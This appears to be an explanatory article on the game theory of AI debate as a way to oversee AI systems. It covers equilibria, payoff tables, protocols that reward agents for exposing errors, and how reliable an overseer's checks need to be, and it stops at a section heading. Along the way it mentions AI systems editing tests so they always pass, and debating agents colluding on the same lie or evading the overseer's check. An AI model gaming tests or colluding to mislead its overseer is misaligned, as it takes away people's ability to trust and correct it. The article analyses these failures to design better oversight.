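# When Truthful Reporting Is the Only Equilibrium of a Debate Between AI Agents

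## Debate and other contests in which AI agents inform an overseer

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that a person cannot judge alone. Two AI agents argue over an answer, and an overseer, usually a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange, checks what it can and rewards the agent that argued better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems more capable than their supervisors. The rules for who speaks when, what the overseer checks and how rewards are assigned are called a protocol, and they make the exchange a game in the mathematical sense. Whether the overseer learns the truth depends on how the agents play once they have learned what the protocol rewards.

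Suppose an agent changes a program, and the change is too long and intricate for the overseer to review. A second agent reviews it and gains by exposing a fault. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) follows such a dispute to its end. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), and denies that the library behaves as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that production runs a different version from the one documented. The overseer can settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the change.

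Software teams already face the shortage of review capacity that makes such a scheme attractive. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. An agent reviewing its own code has no opponent and may not be rewarded for finding faults. More AI review may not be enough either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, which found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews.

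### Why the overseer relies on competition

Instead of holding a contest, an overseer could reward agents for results that a machine can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. But Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that in slightly misconfigured training environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass. Many tasks also have requirements that no one has written down or turned into tests.

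An overseer could also question a single adviser, an arrangement that researchers call consultancy. The adviser then controls which evidence comes up. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers an extreme case in which the overseer must accept the adviser's answer and the adviser prefers the overseer to be wrong, so the overseer is always wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments and reports that human and model judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. However, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cautions that debate has helped where the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and that the benefit has so far not carried over to set-ups with little or no such gap.

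Competition is meant to make lying a losing strategy. In the code example, the overseer checks only one fact, the library version. Suppose the versions differ, so the function is faulty. A coder that defends the library call by citing the documentation will lose at that check. Without that defence its trace fails, and without the trace it cannot defend the function. A coder that foresees this does better to write the function correctly or concede the fault at the start. A reviewer that invents faults runs the same risk, since each invention can lead to a check that it loses. A reward that depends on one small fact can therefore influence what the agents claim about the whole change, which the overseer never examines. This works only if the opponent can find the weak step and the overseer gets the last check right.

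### A game in four cells

In the smallest version of this contest, two agents report whether the change contains a fault. Both know the answer, and each reports truthfully or falsely without first seeing the other's report. If the reports agree, the overseer accepts them and neither agent gains or loses points. If they differ, the agents debate, the overseer makes its check, and the agent that lied loses one point to the other. In each cell below, the first number is the first agent's reward.

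| | Second agent truthful | Second agent false |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent truthful** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **First agent false** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents are the players of the game, and the numbers are their payoffs. A strategy is a player's complete plan. In this table it is a single choice, but in a real debate it includes a response to everything the opponent might say. The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

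A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. If the second agent tells the truth, the first gets 0 for telling the truth and −1 for lying. If the second agent lies, the first gets 1 for telling the truth and 0 for lying. Telling the truth is therefore the first agent's best reply in both cases and, by symmetry, the second agent's too.

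A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. The top left cell, where both agents tell the truth, is an equilibrium because either agent would fall from 0 to −1 by switching to a lie. The bottom right cell, where both tell the same lie, is not, because either agent would rise from 0 to 1 by switching to the truth. In the two remaining cells, the liar gains by switching. Truthful reporting is therefore the table's only equilibrium. The overseer checks nothing when the agents play it, but they agree because of the payoffs they would receive if they disagreed.

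### The proposal of 2018

The protocol of Irving and colleagues is a longer game of this kind. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the overseer then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Neither is assigned a falsehood to defend.

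They hypothesized that optimal play in this game produces honest information far beyond what the overseer could judge unaided. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The rules make refutation easier, because an agent can win by exposing one flaw in its opponent's case and need not answer every point. They acknowledge that whether the assumption holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Later work found that it fails for arguments with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

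Counting primes suits the protocol well. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She correctly says that one of them is 12 or 13, but falsely says that the other is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the false claim, and she has to name a number, say 15. The overseer only has to follow a few additions and check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six at the outset, Bob would have had no error to dispute. Each round halves the range, so sixteen numbers take four rounds and a million take about twenty.

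Irving and colleagues proved a general result behind the example. With optimal play and polynomially many turns, debate lets a polynomial-time overseer, one whose work grows only moderately with the length of the question, decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. If the same overseer checks a single agent's answer instead, it can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the overseer makes no errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the first assumption too strong.

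In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that, for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the overseer must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single step, and the overseer checks that step. This result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

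The 2018 experiment was modest by comparison. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, one argued for the correct label and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the opposing programs chose the six pixels and the lying program had to commit to its label in advance. The programs found their moves by search, without any training, and neither could misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore supports the claim that honesty has an advantage when the evidence cannot be faked, but it does not test whether agents learn to be honest.

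### Why a truthful equilibrium is not enough

Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria of the debate game. Proving only that a truthful equilibrium exists would not rule out others in which both agents lie. Suppose the overseer's check in the earlier table no longer settles anything, so the overseer decides disagreements by a coin toss. When the agents disagree, each now gets 1 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0. Every cell in the table is then 0, 0, and every cell is an equilibrium because neither agent can gain by changing its report. Truthful reporting is one of these equilibria, but so is both agents telling the same lie, and in both cases the overseer sees two agents who agree.

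Rewarding agreement also creates a second equilibrium, even with a perfect check on disagreements. If each agent earns one point when the reports match and nothing when they differ, an agent whose partner lies does best to tell the same lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for acting honestly, but saw that without a prior definition of honesty, the two could settle on false statements that sound consistent. A zero-sum game removes one motive for collusion, because the agents have no joint profit to divide. But *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that agents that share some goal outside the game may still act as one, and that the guarantees of debate could then fail.

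People paid for their reports can settle on an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction, a family of payment rules that reward a person's report by comparing it with other people's reports, for use where no one can check the truth. Three players each secretly received a candy, either M&M's or gummy bears, from a house that gave out the two in unequal proportions. Each then reported a type and earned between $0.10 and $1.50 depending on whether the report matched another player's. Everyone telling the truth and everyone always reporting M&M's were both equilibria, meaning that no player could gain by deviating alone, but the first paid $0.91 on average and the second paid everyone $1.50. Over twenty rounds, the share of games in which all players reported M&M's regardless of what they held rose from 8%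 to about 46%. About 5% of games ended in the truthful equilibrium.

The obvious way to discourage players from all agreeing on the same uninformative report is to pay them less for it. Gao and colleagues tried a four-player rule under which uniform reports earned $0.15 each and truthful ones $0.50 on average. Fewer than 2% of games settled on uniform reports, but none reached the truthful equilibrium. Under a flat payment that ignored the reports, two thirds of players were truthful throughout. The players were human and no overseer checked their reports, so these percentages are weak evidence about AI debate. But they do show that the existence of a truthful equilibrium isn't enough to make players reach it, and that a badly chosen reward can produce less truthful reporting than a flat payment.

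A debate's only equilibrium can also be one that leads the overseer to the wrong answer. In a second model, Sornwanee has several agents answer a question with two possible answers. They answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the debate ends without a check. Otherwise the agents present evidence, and the answer that more agents support wins. The true answer wins ties because it is slightly easier to support. The reward goes to one randomly chosen agent among those that gave the winning answer. All the agents slightly prefer that the overseer be wrong.

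With two agents, if the first lies, the second can contradict it, win the tie and collect the whole reward. The first therefore tells the truth, and the second agrees because it would lose by objecting. With three agents, there are no ties. If the first tells the truth, the second does better to lie, because the third will then side with the lie, which it slightly prefers, and two agents will share the reward instead of three. The first agent foresees this and lies, and the others do the same. More generally, an even number of agents all tell the truth and an odd number all lie, provided each would also act in its own interest at points of the game that play never reaches. The pattern reverses when the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the overseer to be right. In either case the agents answer unanimously, so the overseer never hears a debate.

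Training alone does not prevent agents from settling on false reports. It strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, and at an equilibrium neither agent can earn more by changing only its own behaviour, whether its reports are true or false. Two copies of one model also start with the same habits. If both lean towards the same false answer, they may start at an equilibrium where both report it, and neither has a reason to change. Buhl and colleagues therefore split the argument for a debate-trained system into separate claims, including that training has come close to an equilibrium of the game and that at such an equilibrium the system errs in only a small fraction of cases. The second claim is of little use if it covers only the equilibrium the designer intended. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads the answering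 agent to be correct on almost all questions.

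## What has to be unique, and under which equilibrium concept

A "unique truthful equilibrium" could mean that all equilibria give the agents the same payoffs, that all of them lead the overseer to the same answer, or that only one set of strategies is an equilibrium. The overseer cares mainly about the answer. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium payoff, including games in which both agents lie, and protocols usually can't guarantee unique strategies. Whether each claim holds also depends on the equilibrium concept, because some concepts allow equilibria that rely on threats no self-interested agent would carry out.

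### Payoffs, answers and strategies

Suppose one agent hides an error in the first or second half of an argument, and the other can inspect only one half. The inspector wins a point from the hider if it finds the error and loses one to the hider if it doesn't. An agent that always picks the same half loses once its opponent notices, but one that picks by coin toss averages 0 points whatever its opponent does. Game theorists call a plan that picks at random a mixed strategy.

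John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a balance of this kind. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states his minimax theorem as follows:

max over σ₁ of min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂) = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂)

Here u₁ is the first agent's average payoff, s₁ and s₂ are single plans, and σ₁ and σ₂ are mixed strategies. The left side is the highest average payoff the first agent can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest the second agent can hold it to. By the theorem, both equal the same number, called the value of the game, which is 0 in the example. No Nash equilibrium can give the first agent less than the value, because it could do better by switching to a strategy that guarantees the value. No Nash equilibrium can give it more, because the second agent could do better by switching to a strategy that holds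 the first agent to the value. All Nash equilibria therefore give the same average payoffs.

This does not determine which answer the agents will give. Suppose two agents must say whether a program contains 3, 4 or 7 faults, and the true number is 3. The overseer's check shows that 7 is wrong but cannot tell 3 from 4. An agent that says 7 loses a point to an opponent that says 3 or 4. If one says 3 and the other says 4, the overseer tosses a coin, so each agent's average score is 0. If they agree, the overseer accepts their answer and neither gains or loses points.

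| | Second agent says 3 | Second agent says 4 | Second agent says 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent says 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **First agent says 4** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| **First agent says 7** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The four cells without a 7 are all equilibria, and all give a payoff of 0, as the theorem requires. In one of them both agents say 4, and the overseer accepts a wrong count. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) points out that von Neumann's theorem also makes the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game interchangeable, as these cells show. If the two agents take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is an equilibrium too. An agent that says 4 therefore loses nothing by it, whichever equilibrium its opponent's strategy comes from.

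Outside zero-sum games, even the payoff can differ between equilibria. In the candy game of Gao and colleagues, the uninformative equilibrium paid more than the truthful one.

Outcome uniqueness means that every equilibrium leads the overseer to the true answer. The fault-counting game lacks it, but would have it if the check could also expose 4. Strategy uniqueness is stronger and means that only one set of strategies is an equilibrium, and that every agent reports truthfully in it. The four-cell game of truthful and false reports had both properties, but longer debates seldom have strategy uniqueness. In the dispute over the number of primes below 16, suppose that Alice correctly says six and Bob's role is to dispute her. He loses whichever half of the range he challenges first, so he has no reason to prefer either. Every order of challenges belongs to some equilibrium, and the overseer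 learns the right count in every equilibrium. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict need not determine which arguments the agents use to support it.

### When the protocol assigns sides

Some protocols tell one agent to argue for "yes" and the other to argue for "no". One of them must then defend a falsehood, so they cannot both tell the truth. This does not apply to all zero-sum debate, since the 2018 protocol lets both agents give the same answer. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* therefore generalises too far when it says that in the desired equilibrium the first agent gives the best answer and the second finds a plausible lie. But where the agents have to differ, researchers with a tool that detected deliberate deception inside a model could not simply penalise deception during training, because one agent's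 role would require it.

When agents are assigned sides, the claim to prove is about the verdict, and the unique payoff helps prove it. If the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, an agent that wins with probability p averages 2p − 1. Since this average is the same in every equilibrium, so is p. If the agent defending the truth averages 1, the overseer always reaches the truth, and if it averages 0.6, the overseer reaches the truth 80% of the time. The inference fails when agents choose their own answers, because two agents that tell the same lie split the points evenly, just as two truthful agents do.

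The forum post proposes dropping the zero-sum rule to restore honesty for both agents. The agents take turns, and an agent whose objection seems to defeat the previous statement gains 1 point while its opponent loses 2. An agent that concedes loses no further points. A false objection earns 1 point but loses 2 if the opponent gets to refute it. If the opponent gets that chance more than half the time, an agent with no true objection does better to concede, and honest play by both agents is an equilibrium.

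The proposal allows an equilibrium in which both agents are honest but does not make it unique, and the post acknowledges that it may be one of many. If every argument, true or false, has some reply that would convince the overseer, an agent that is unsure of its opponent cannot count on true statements being safer than false ones. In a later edit, the author conceded that the overseer could not then tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and that the post gives little reason to prefer its scoring.

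### Two definitions of success

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formally defines outcome uniqueness. In its model, chance picks the state of the world, w, and both agents see it. They choose their answers simultaneously and then take turns arguing. When the argument ends, the overseer makes one check and assigns zero-sum rewards. The overseer adopts the answer of the agent with the higher reward, or picks one at random if they tie. A function τ measures how far the adopted answer is from the truth.

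A debate is ε-truth promoting in the world w if τ is at most ε at the end of every debate that could occur under any Nash equilibrium. It is ε-truth promoting without qualification if this holds in every world that chance could pick. When ε is 0, Kovařík and Carey call the debate truth promoting. In the fault-counting game, the worst equilibrium answer is 4 and the truth is 3, so the game is 1-truth promoting in that world but not ε-truth promoting for any ε below 1.

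The definition covers debates of any length because a long debate reduces to a payoff table like the one for fault counting. Once the agents have given their answers, the argument that follows is a zero-sum game with a value. Agents that expect to argue as well as possible can treat that value as their payoff for the pair of answers. If the protocol picks the first speaker at random and otherwise treats the agents alike, the table is symmetric. A designer can therefore search for untruthful equilibria in two stages. The first is to work out who would win the argument for each pair of answers, and the second is to find the pairs where neither agent would gain by switching.

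Even if a debate has only one equilibrium answer, we still have to check whether that answer is true. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, where the overseer sees only part of the evidence, the only optimal answer can be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that debate produce correct answers to almost all questions in every equilibrium. This criterion counts errors instead of measuring their size. The questions have yes-or-no answers and come from a probability distribution, so the guarantee is average-case. Kovařík and Carey's main definition is worst-case, but they also define an average version, in which the expected error is at most ε in each Nash equilibrium.

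The difference between an average-case and a worst-case guarantee matters when errors can cluster. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 changes to a program, 20 of which affect how it stores passwords. A guarantee of 99.8% correct answers allows 20 errors, and all of them could fall on the password changes. An attacker who discovers which questions produce errors can also ask only those. The guarantee also weakens if the agents go to work on questions unlike those in training, because average accuracy on one set of questions is weak evidence of accuracy on another. A worst-case guarantee has none of these weaknesses, but it is harder to prove. Li and colleagues point out that an average-case guarantee still ensures that agents trained to maximise their expected win rate end up honest on all but a small fraction of questions.

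### What each concept assumes

The strength of a claim about "every equilibrium" depends on what counts as an equilibrium. Work on AI debate and related topics uses five solution concepts.

| Concept | What it assumes about the agents |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each plays a best reply to what the other in fact does |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | Each would also play a best reply at points that play never reaches |
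| Strong sequential equilibrium | At unreached points, each agent's plan is a best reply whatever it believes about moves it has not seen |
| Stackelberg equilibrium | The leader can bind itself to a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays a best reply |
| Dominant strategy | Each recognises the strategy that serves it at least as well as any other, without predicting its opponent |

Subgame perfection and strong sequential equilibrium rule out some Nash equilibria and add none, which makes it easier to prove that every remaining equilibrium is truthful. But they require a further assumption about the agents, and trained models that do not satisfy it may settle on one of the discarded equilibria. A dominant strategy requires much weaker assumptions about the agents but more from the protocol, which has to make truthful reporting the best choice whatever the opponent does.

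### Paying two agents to check a colouring

A small protocol with payments in dollars shows what subgame perfection adds. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. It is 3-colourable if someone can paint each point one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. For example, three points all joined to one another are 3-colourable, but four are not. Deciding whether a large graph is 3-colourable is hard, but anyone can check a single line in a proposed colouring by comparing the colours at its two ends.

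*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) uses this fact to let an overseer settle the question after looking at only two points. The overseer first asks one agent whether the graph is 3-colourable. The agent receives $1 if it says no and must supply a colouring if it says yes. The overseer then asks a second agent whether the colouring is valid. The second agent can accept the colouring or accuse the first agent by naming a line whose ends have the same colour. The overseer checks that line and pays as follows.

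| First agent supplies | Second agent | First agent receives | Second agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A valid colouring | accepts | $2 | $1 |
| A valid colouring | accuses, wrongly | $2 | $0 |
| An invalid colouring | accepts | $2 | $1 |
| An invalid colouring | names a bad line | $0 | $2 |

An accusation that names a good line in an invalid colouring also fails, and pays the same as a wrongful one.

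Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move, which here belongs to the second agent. If the colouring is valid, the agent gets $1 for accepting and nothing for accusing, so it accepts. If the colouring is invalid, the agent gets $2 for naming a bad line and $1 for accepting, so it accuses.

The first agent can work this out in advance. If the graph is colourable, a valid colouring earns it $2, a false "no" earns $1, and an invalid colouring earns nothing, so it supplies a valid colouring. If the graph is not colourable, any colouring is invalid and earns nothing, while an honest "no" earns $1, so it says no. The answer is right in both cases, but the strategies are not unique. Three mutually joined points, for example, have six valid colourings, and each pays the first agent $2.

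In this protocol, plain Nash equilibrium is enough to rule out a false "no". A valid colouring pays the first agent $2 even if the second agent wrongly accuses it, so "no" is never the better choice on a colourable graph, whatever the second agent plans to do.

Changing one payment removes that protection. In an illustrative variant, which Chen and colleagues do not propose, the first agent receives nothing after a false accusation instead of $2. An overseer might adopt such a rule to avoid paying for disputed work. Take the three mutually joined points, which are colourable, and suppose the second agent plans to accuse every colouring it sees, naming a bad line if there is one and any line if there is not. The first agent now expects to receive nothing for a valid colouring and $1 for a false "no", so it says no. The second agent then never has to act, so changing its plan alone would not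 alter its payment. Since neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, this is a Nash equilibrium, and the overseer gets the wrong answer.

The equilibrium depends on an empty threat. If the first agent supplied a valid colouring, the second would earn $1 by accepting it and nothing by carrying out its plan to accuse. Subgame perfection requires the second agent's plan to be a best reply even at that point, which play never reaches in this equilibrium. The second agent must then accept valid colourings, so the first can expect $2 for supplying one, and falsely answering "no" is no longer part of an equilibrium.

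This is a strong assumption for trained agents. Training rewards what agents do in situations they meet, and if the first agent always says no, the second never meets a valid colouring. The second agent may keep its disposition to accuse because no reward has ever discouraged it. The original payments do not depend on such dispositions when the graph is colourable, which is a reason to prefer them.

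### When agents cannot see each other's moves

Subgame perfection tests an agent's plan only at points where the rest of the play forms a game of its own, and there may be few such points when moves are hidden. Suppose that in the variant the second agent learns that the first has supplied a colouring but cannot see the colours, and must either accept it or name a line blindly. Suppose also that the first agent can supply only two colourings, a valid one and an invalid one that paints every point red.

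The false "no" now survives subgame perfection. The second agent can plan to accuse because it believes that any colouring it receives will be the lazy one. Accusing pays $2 against the lazy colouring and nothing against the valid one, while accepting always pays $1, so accusing is a best reply if the lazy colouring is at least as likely as the valid one. The first agent never supplies a colouring, so nothing in play contradicts the belief.

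Strong sequential equilibrium, which Chen and colleagues introduced for games with private messages, rules out this case. At a point that play does not reach, an agent's plan must be a best reply under every belief about the hidden moves, which means it must be a best reply to each possible history. Accusing is a bad reply to the valid colouring, so the equilibrium is ruled out. The older sequential equilibrium would allow it, because it requires only that the agent's beliefs be consistent.

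The test is so strict that some games have no strong sequential equilibrium, and any claim about every such equilibrium is then trivially true. Chen and colleagues therefore call a protocol correct if an equilibrium of the required kind exists and the overseer gets the right answer with certainty in every such equilibrium.

They also work back from the end of the game, keeping only equilibria that pay each agent acting in a part of the game at least as much as any other equilibrium there. This excludes cases in which several agents are stuck giving wrong answers although all would earn more in another equilibrium. It also assumes that agents will settle on the equilibrium that pays them all best, which helps the overseer only if that equilibrium is the truthful one. In the candy game, the same rule would have selected the equilibrium in which everyone reports M&M's.

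### Who commits first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees the commitment before replying. Conitzer uses a four-cell game to show what this change in timing can affect. The first player chooses a row and the second a column.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose at the same time, the first player chooses Up, which gives it a higher payoff in either column. The second then does best with Left, and both get 1. If the first player can commit to Down, the second prefers Right and the first gets 2. Announcing Down without being bound to it would not work, because the first player would still gain by choosing Up. The first player does even better by committing to a mixed strategy. If it is bound to choose Down with probability 0.51 and Up with probability 0.49, Right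 is still the second player's better reply, and the first player averages 2.49.

In two-player zero-sum games, commitment brings no such advantage. Conitzer shows that a leader's best mixed strategies are exactly its Nash strategies. In the game of the hidden error, an agent can safely reveal that it will choose a half of the argument by coin toss, although it would lose every time if it committed to one half and its opponent knew which.

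The order of commitment matters more when the overseer is a player. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between two neural networks, an overseer and a more powerful prover. The overseer earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the overseer answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. A good arrangement is for the prover to send the coordinates of a plus and for the overseer to look there. This arrangement is complete because the prover can point to a plus whenever the image has one, and sound because no coordinates will fool the overseer when it has none.

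When the two networks fix their strategies simultaneously and before seeing the image, this arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends noise and the overseer ignores it. Neither network can start a useful exchange alone, because the overseer would learn nothing by paying attention to noise and the prover would achieve nothing by sending coordinates that the overseer ignores.

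Letting the overseer commit first removes the second equilibrium. If it commits to checking coordinates, the prover's best reply is to send correct ones whenever it can, and the overseer then answers better than it could by ignoring them. Anil and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg equilibrium is complete and sound if the overseer commits first, before seeing the question. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a corresponding result for a game with a separate translator between a solver and the overseer. In that game, the translator is also faithful to the solver in every equilibrium where the overseer commits first.

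The opposite order fails because a prover that commits first does best to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer, since anything informative would help the overseer recognise the cases where it should say no. Anil and colleagues call this flooding the zone. If the overseer chooses its strategy after seeing the question, it can output the right answer regardless of any message, so the game can be in equilibrium even though the overseer has learned no way to check anything. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings and found that every equilibrium is good only in the two where the overseer commits before anything else happens.

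An overseer in AI debate acts as the leader when it publishes its rules in advance and always applies them. The commitment has to be genuine, because if the agents expect the overseer to waive its checks when a debate runs long, they will respond to the rules they expect rather than the published ones.

The leader can also be one of the agents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in prover-estimator debate, the answering agent is almost always right in Stackelberg equilibria where it leads. The other agent's strategy is built by repeatedly consulting the answering agent's strategy, so it exists only once that strategy is fixed. The equality between Stackelberg and Nash strategies does not apply here, because it assumes that agents can randomize freely over all their plans, while these agents each pick one strategy from a limited set. Li and colleagues consider the guarantee much weaker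 than a dominant strategy, because each dishonest strategy may have a winning reply even if no single reply beats them all.

### Truth as a dominant strategy

An agent with a dominant strategy does not need to know who commits first or what its opponent believes. In the original four-cell game of truthful and false reports, an agent scores one point more by telling the truth than by lying, whatever the other agent does. Truthful reporting is therefore strictly dominant for both agents, and no other equilibrium of any kind can exist.

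The usual definition is looser and requires only that a dominant strategy do at least as well as the alternatives, which doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. When the overseer decided disagreements by coin toss, both truth-telling and lying met this definition. Readers of a proof that honesty is dominant therefore need to check whether it shows that honesty does strictly better than the alternatives.

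Assigned sides again make the task easier. If one strategy lets the agent defending the truth win against every opponent, the game's value to that agent is 1, and the true side must win in every Nash equilibrium, including those in which agents use other strategies. Li and colleagues come close to this with a protocol in which an honest agent on the correct side wins with certainty or near certainty whatever its opponent does. They expect training to be more stable for dominant strategies than for Stackelberg equilibria, though their argument is theoretical.

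### How much a lie costs

All five concepts treat a loss of a billionth of a cent like a loss of a dollar, but real agents may not. Chen and colleagues therefore use the utility gap to measure how much an agent loses by departing from the truth. They scale the payments so that the total lies between −1 and 1. A protocol has a utility gap of α if, whenever the agents' strategies lead the overseer to a wrong answer, some agent that has departed from the intended equilibrium could gain more than 1/α by returning to it in a part of the game that play reaches. A larger α gives a weaker guarantee because the agent may have less to gain by returning.

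In the colouring protocol, the loss is at least $1. A first agent that falsely says "no" loses $1, since a valid colouring would have earned $2. An agent that gives an invalid colouring and is exposed by the second agent also ends up $1 worse off than if it had honestly said "no". The protocol never pays more than $3 for a colouring, so the loss is about a third of the maximum payment, regardless of the graph's size.

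The loss has to fall on an agent that could have prevented the error. Suppose the graph is not colourable, the first agent supplies an invalid colouring, and the second accepts it. The first agent receives $2, more than it would have earned by being honest, and the two together receive $3, the most the protocol pays for a colouring. The error therefore can't be detected from the total alone. The outcome is not an equilibrium because the second agent could have earned $1 more by naming a bad line.

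A unique truthful equilibrium is fragile if the reward for telling the truth is only slightly larger than the reward for lying. If the stake in the four-cell game is 0.001 instead of one point, truth is still strictly dominant and the equilibrium is still unique. But if an agent has another reason to lie that is worth 0.01 to it, lying becomes the dominant strategy. Such a small difference would also be hard to detect in training. If rewards vary from one debate to the next by about one point for unrelated reasons, the average over a million debates still has a typical error of 0.001, as large as the advantage of telling the truth.

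Chen and colleagues proved that protocols whose gap grows only polynomially with the length of the question can decide exactly the problems in P^NEXP. These are the problems a polynomial-time computer could solve if it could repeatedly get answers to questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. The result assumes agents with unlimited computing power, as does Irving and colleagues' result for debate.

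With exponential gaps, protocols can decide a class of problems at least as large, but the incentives become tiny. The overseer can ask one agent a random question and use the reply only if the question is the one it needed to check. With a question of 100 random bits, that happens about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A perfectly rational agent would still answer honestly because of that chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarantees of this kind do not lead to meaningful protocols.

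A large gap on each question can also shrink when training averages over many questions. An agent that lies on one question in 10,000, and loses a third of a point each time, loses only about 0.00003 points per question on average. Its strategy therefore scores almost as well as complete honesty. If it lies on the question about password storage, the overseer loses the protection that the worst-case guarantee was meant to provide.

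For these reasons, a claim that also covers approximate equilibria is more useful than one about exact equilibria alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for approximate equilibria, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount, α, by switching strategies (this α is different from the one in the utility gap). In the four-cell game with stakes of 0.001, two agents that tell the same lie are in an approximate equilibrium once α reaches 0.001, although the only exact equilibrium is truthful.

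## How reliable the overseer's checks must be

In the four-cell game of truthful and false reports, the overseer always identifies the liar when the agents disagree. Real checks are less reliable, since a reviewer can misread the documentation and faulty code can pass a test. The number of mistakes a protocol can tolerate depends largely on how much it rewards the agents for agreeing, because the overseer normally doesn't check an answer they agree on.

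### A model with imperfect checks

The following illustrative model does not come from the literature. Two agents know whether a program contains a fault, and they simultaneously report yes or no. If the reports agree, the overseer accepts them and each agent receives *a* points, where *a* can be negative. If they differ, the overseer runs a check that is correct with probability *q*. The agent whose report matches the check gains 1 point and the other loses 1.

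In a disagreement, the truthful agent wins with probability q and loses otherwise, so its average payoff is 2q − 1 and the liar's is 1 − 2q.

| | Second agent truthful | Second agent false |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent truthful** | a, a | 2q − 1, 1 − 2q |
| **First agent false** | 1 − 2q, 2q − 1 | a, a |

Telling the truth is better than lying against a truthful opponent if a > 1 − 2q, and against a lying opponent if a < 2q − 1. Telling the truth is therefore strictly dominant exactly when |a| < 2q − 1.

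If the agents get no reward for agreeing, the game is zero-sum and any check better than a coin toss is enough. An overseer whose checks are right 51% of the time then receives the true answer every time, because the agents never disagree in equilibrium. However, an agent earns only 0.02 points more by telling the truth than by lying, a difference that random variation in rewards could easily hide during training.

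The overseer's checks must be more reliable if it rewards agreement. Suppose q is 0.8 and the overseer gives each agent 0.8 for agreeing, to discourage needless disputes. Two liars then get 0.8 each, and either would get only 2q − 1, or 0.6, by switching to the truth. Joint lying is therefore an equilibrium, as is joint truth-telling. An agent does better by lying only if it is more than 87.5% sure that its partner will lie. Unrelated agents would seldom be that sure of each other, but two copies of one model with the same habits might be.

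Penalising agreement causes a different problem. If a is −0.8, two truthful agents lose 0.8 each, and either would lose only 0.6 by lying and provoking a dispute. In the equilibria without randomisation, one agent tells the truth and the other lies, so the overseer gets a debate every time and the right answer 80% of the time.

### Checks no better than a coin toss

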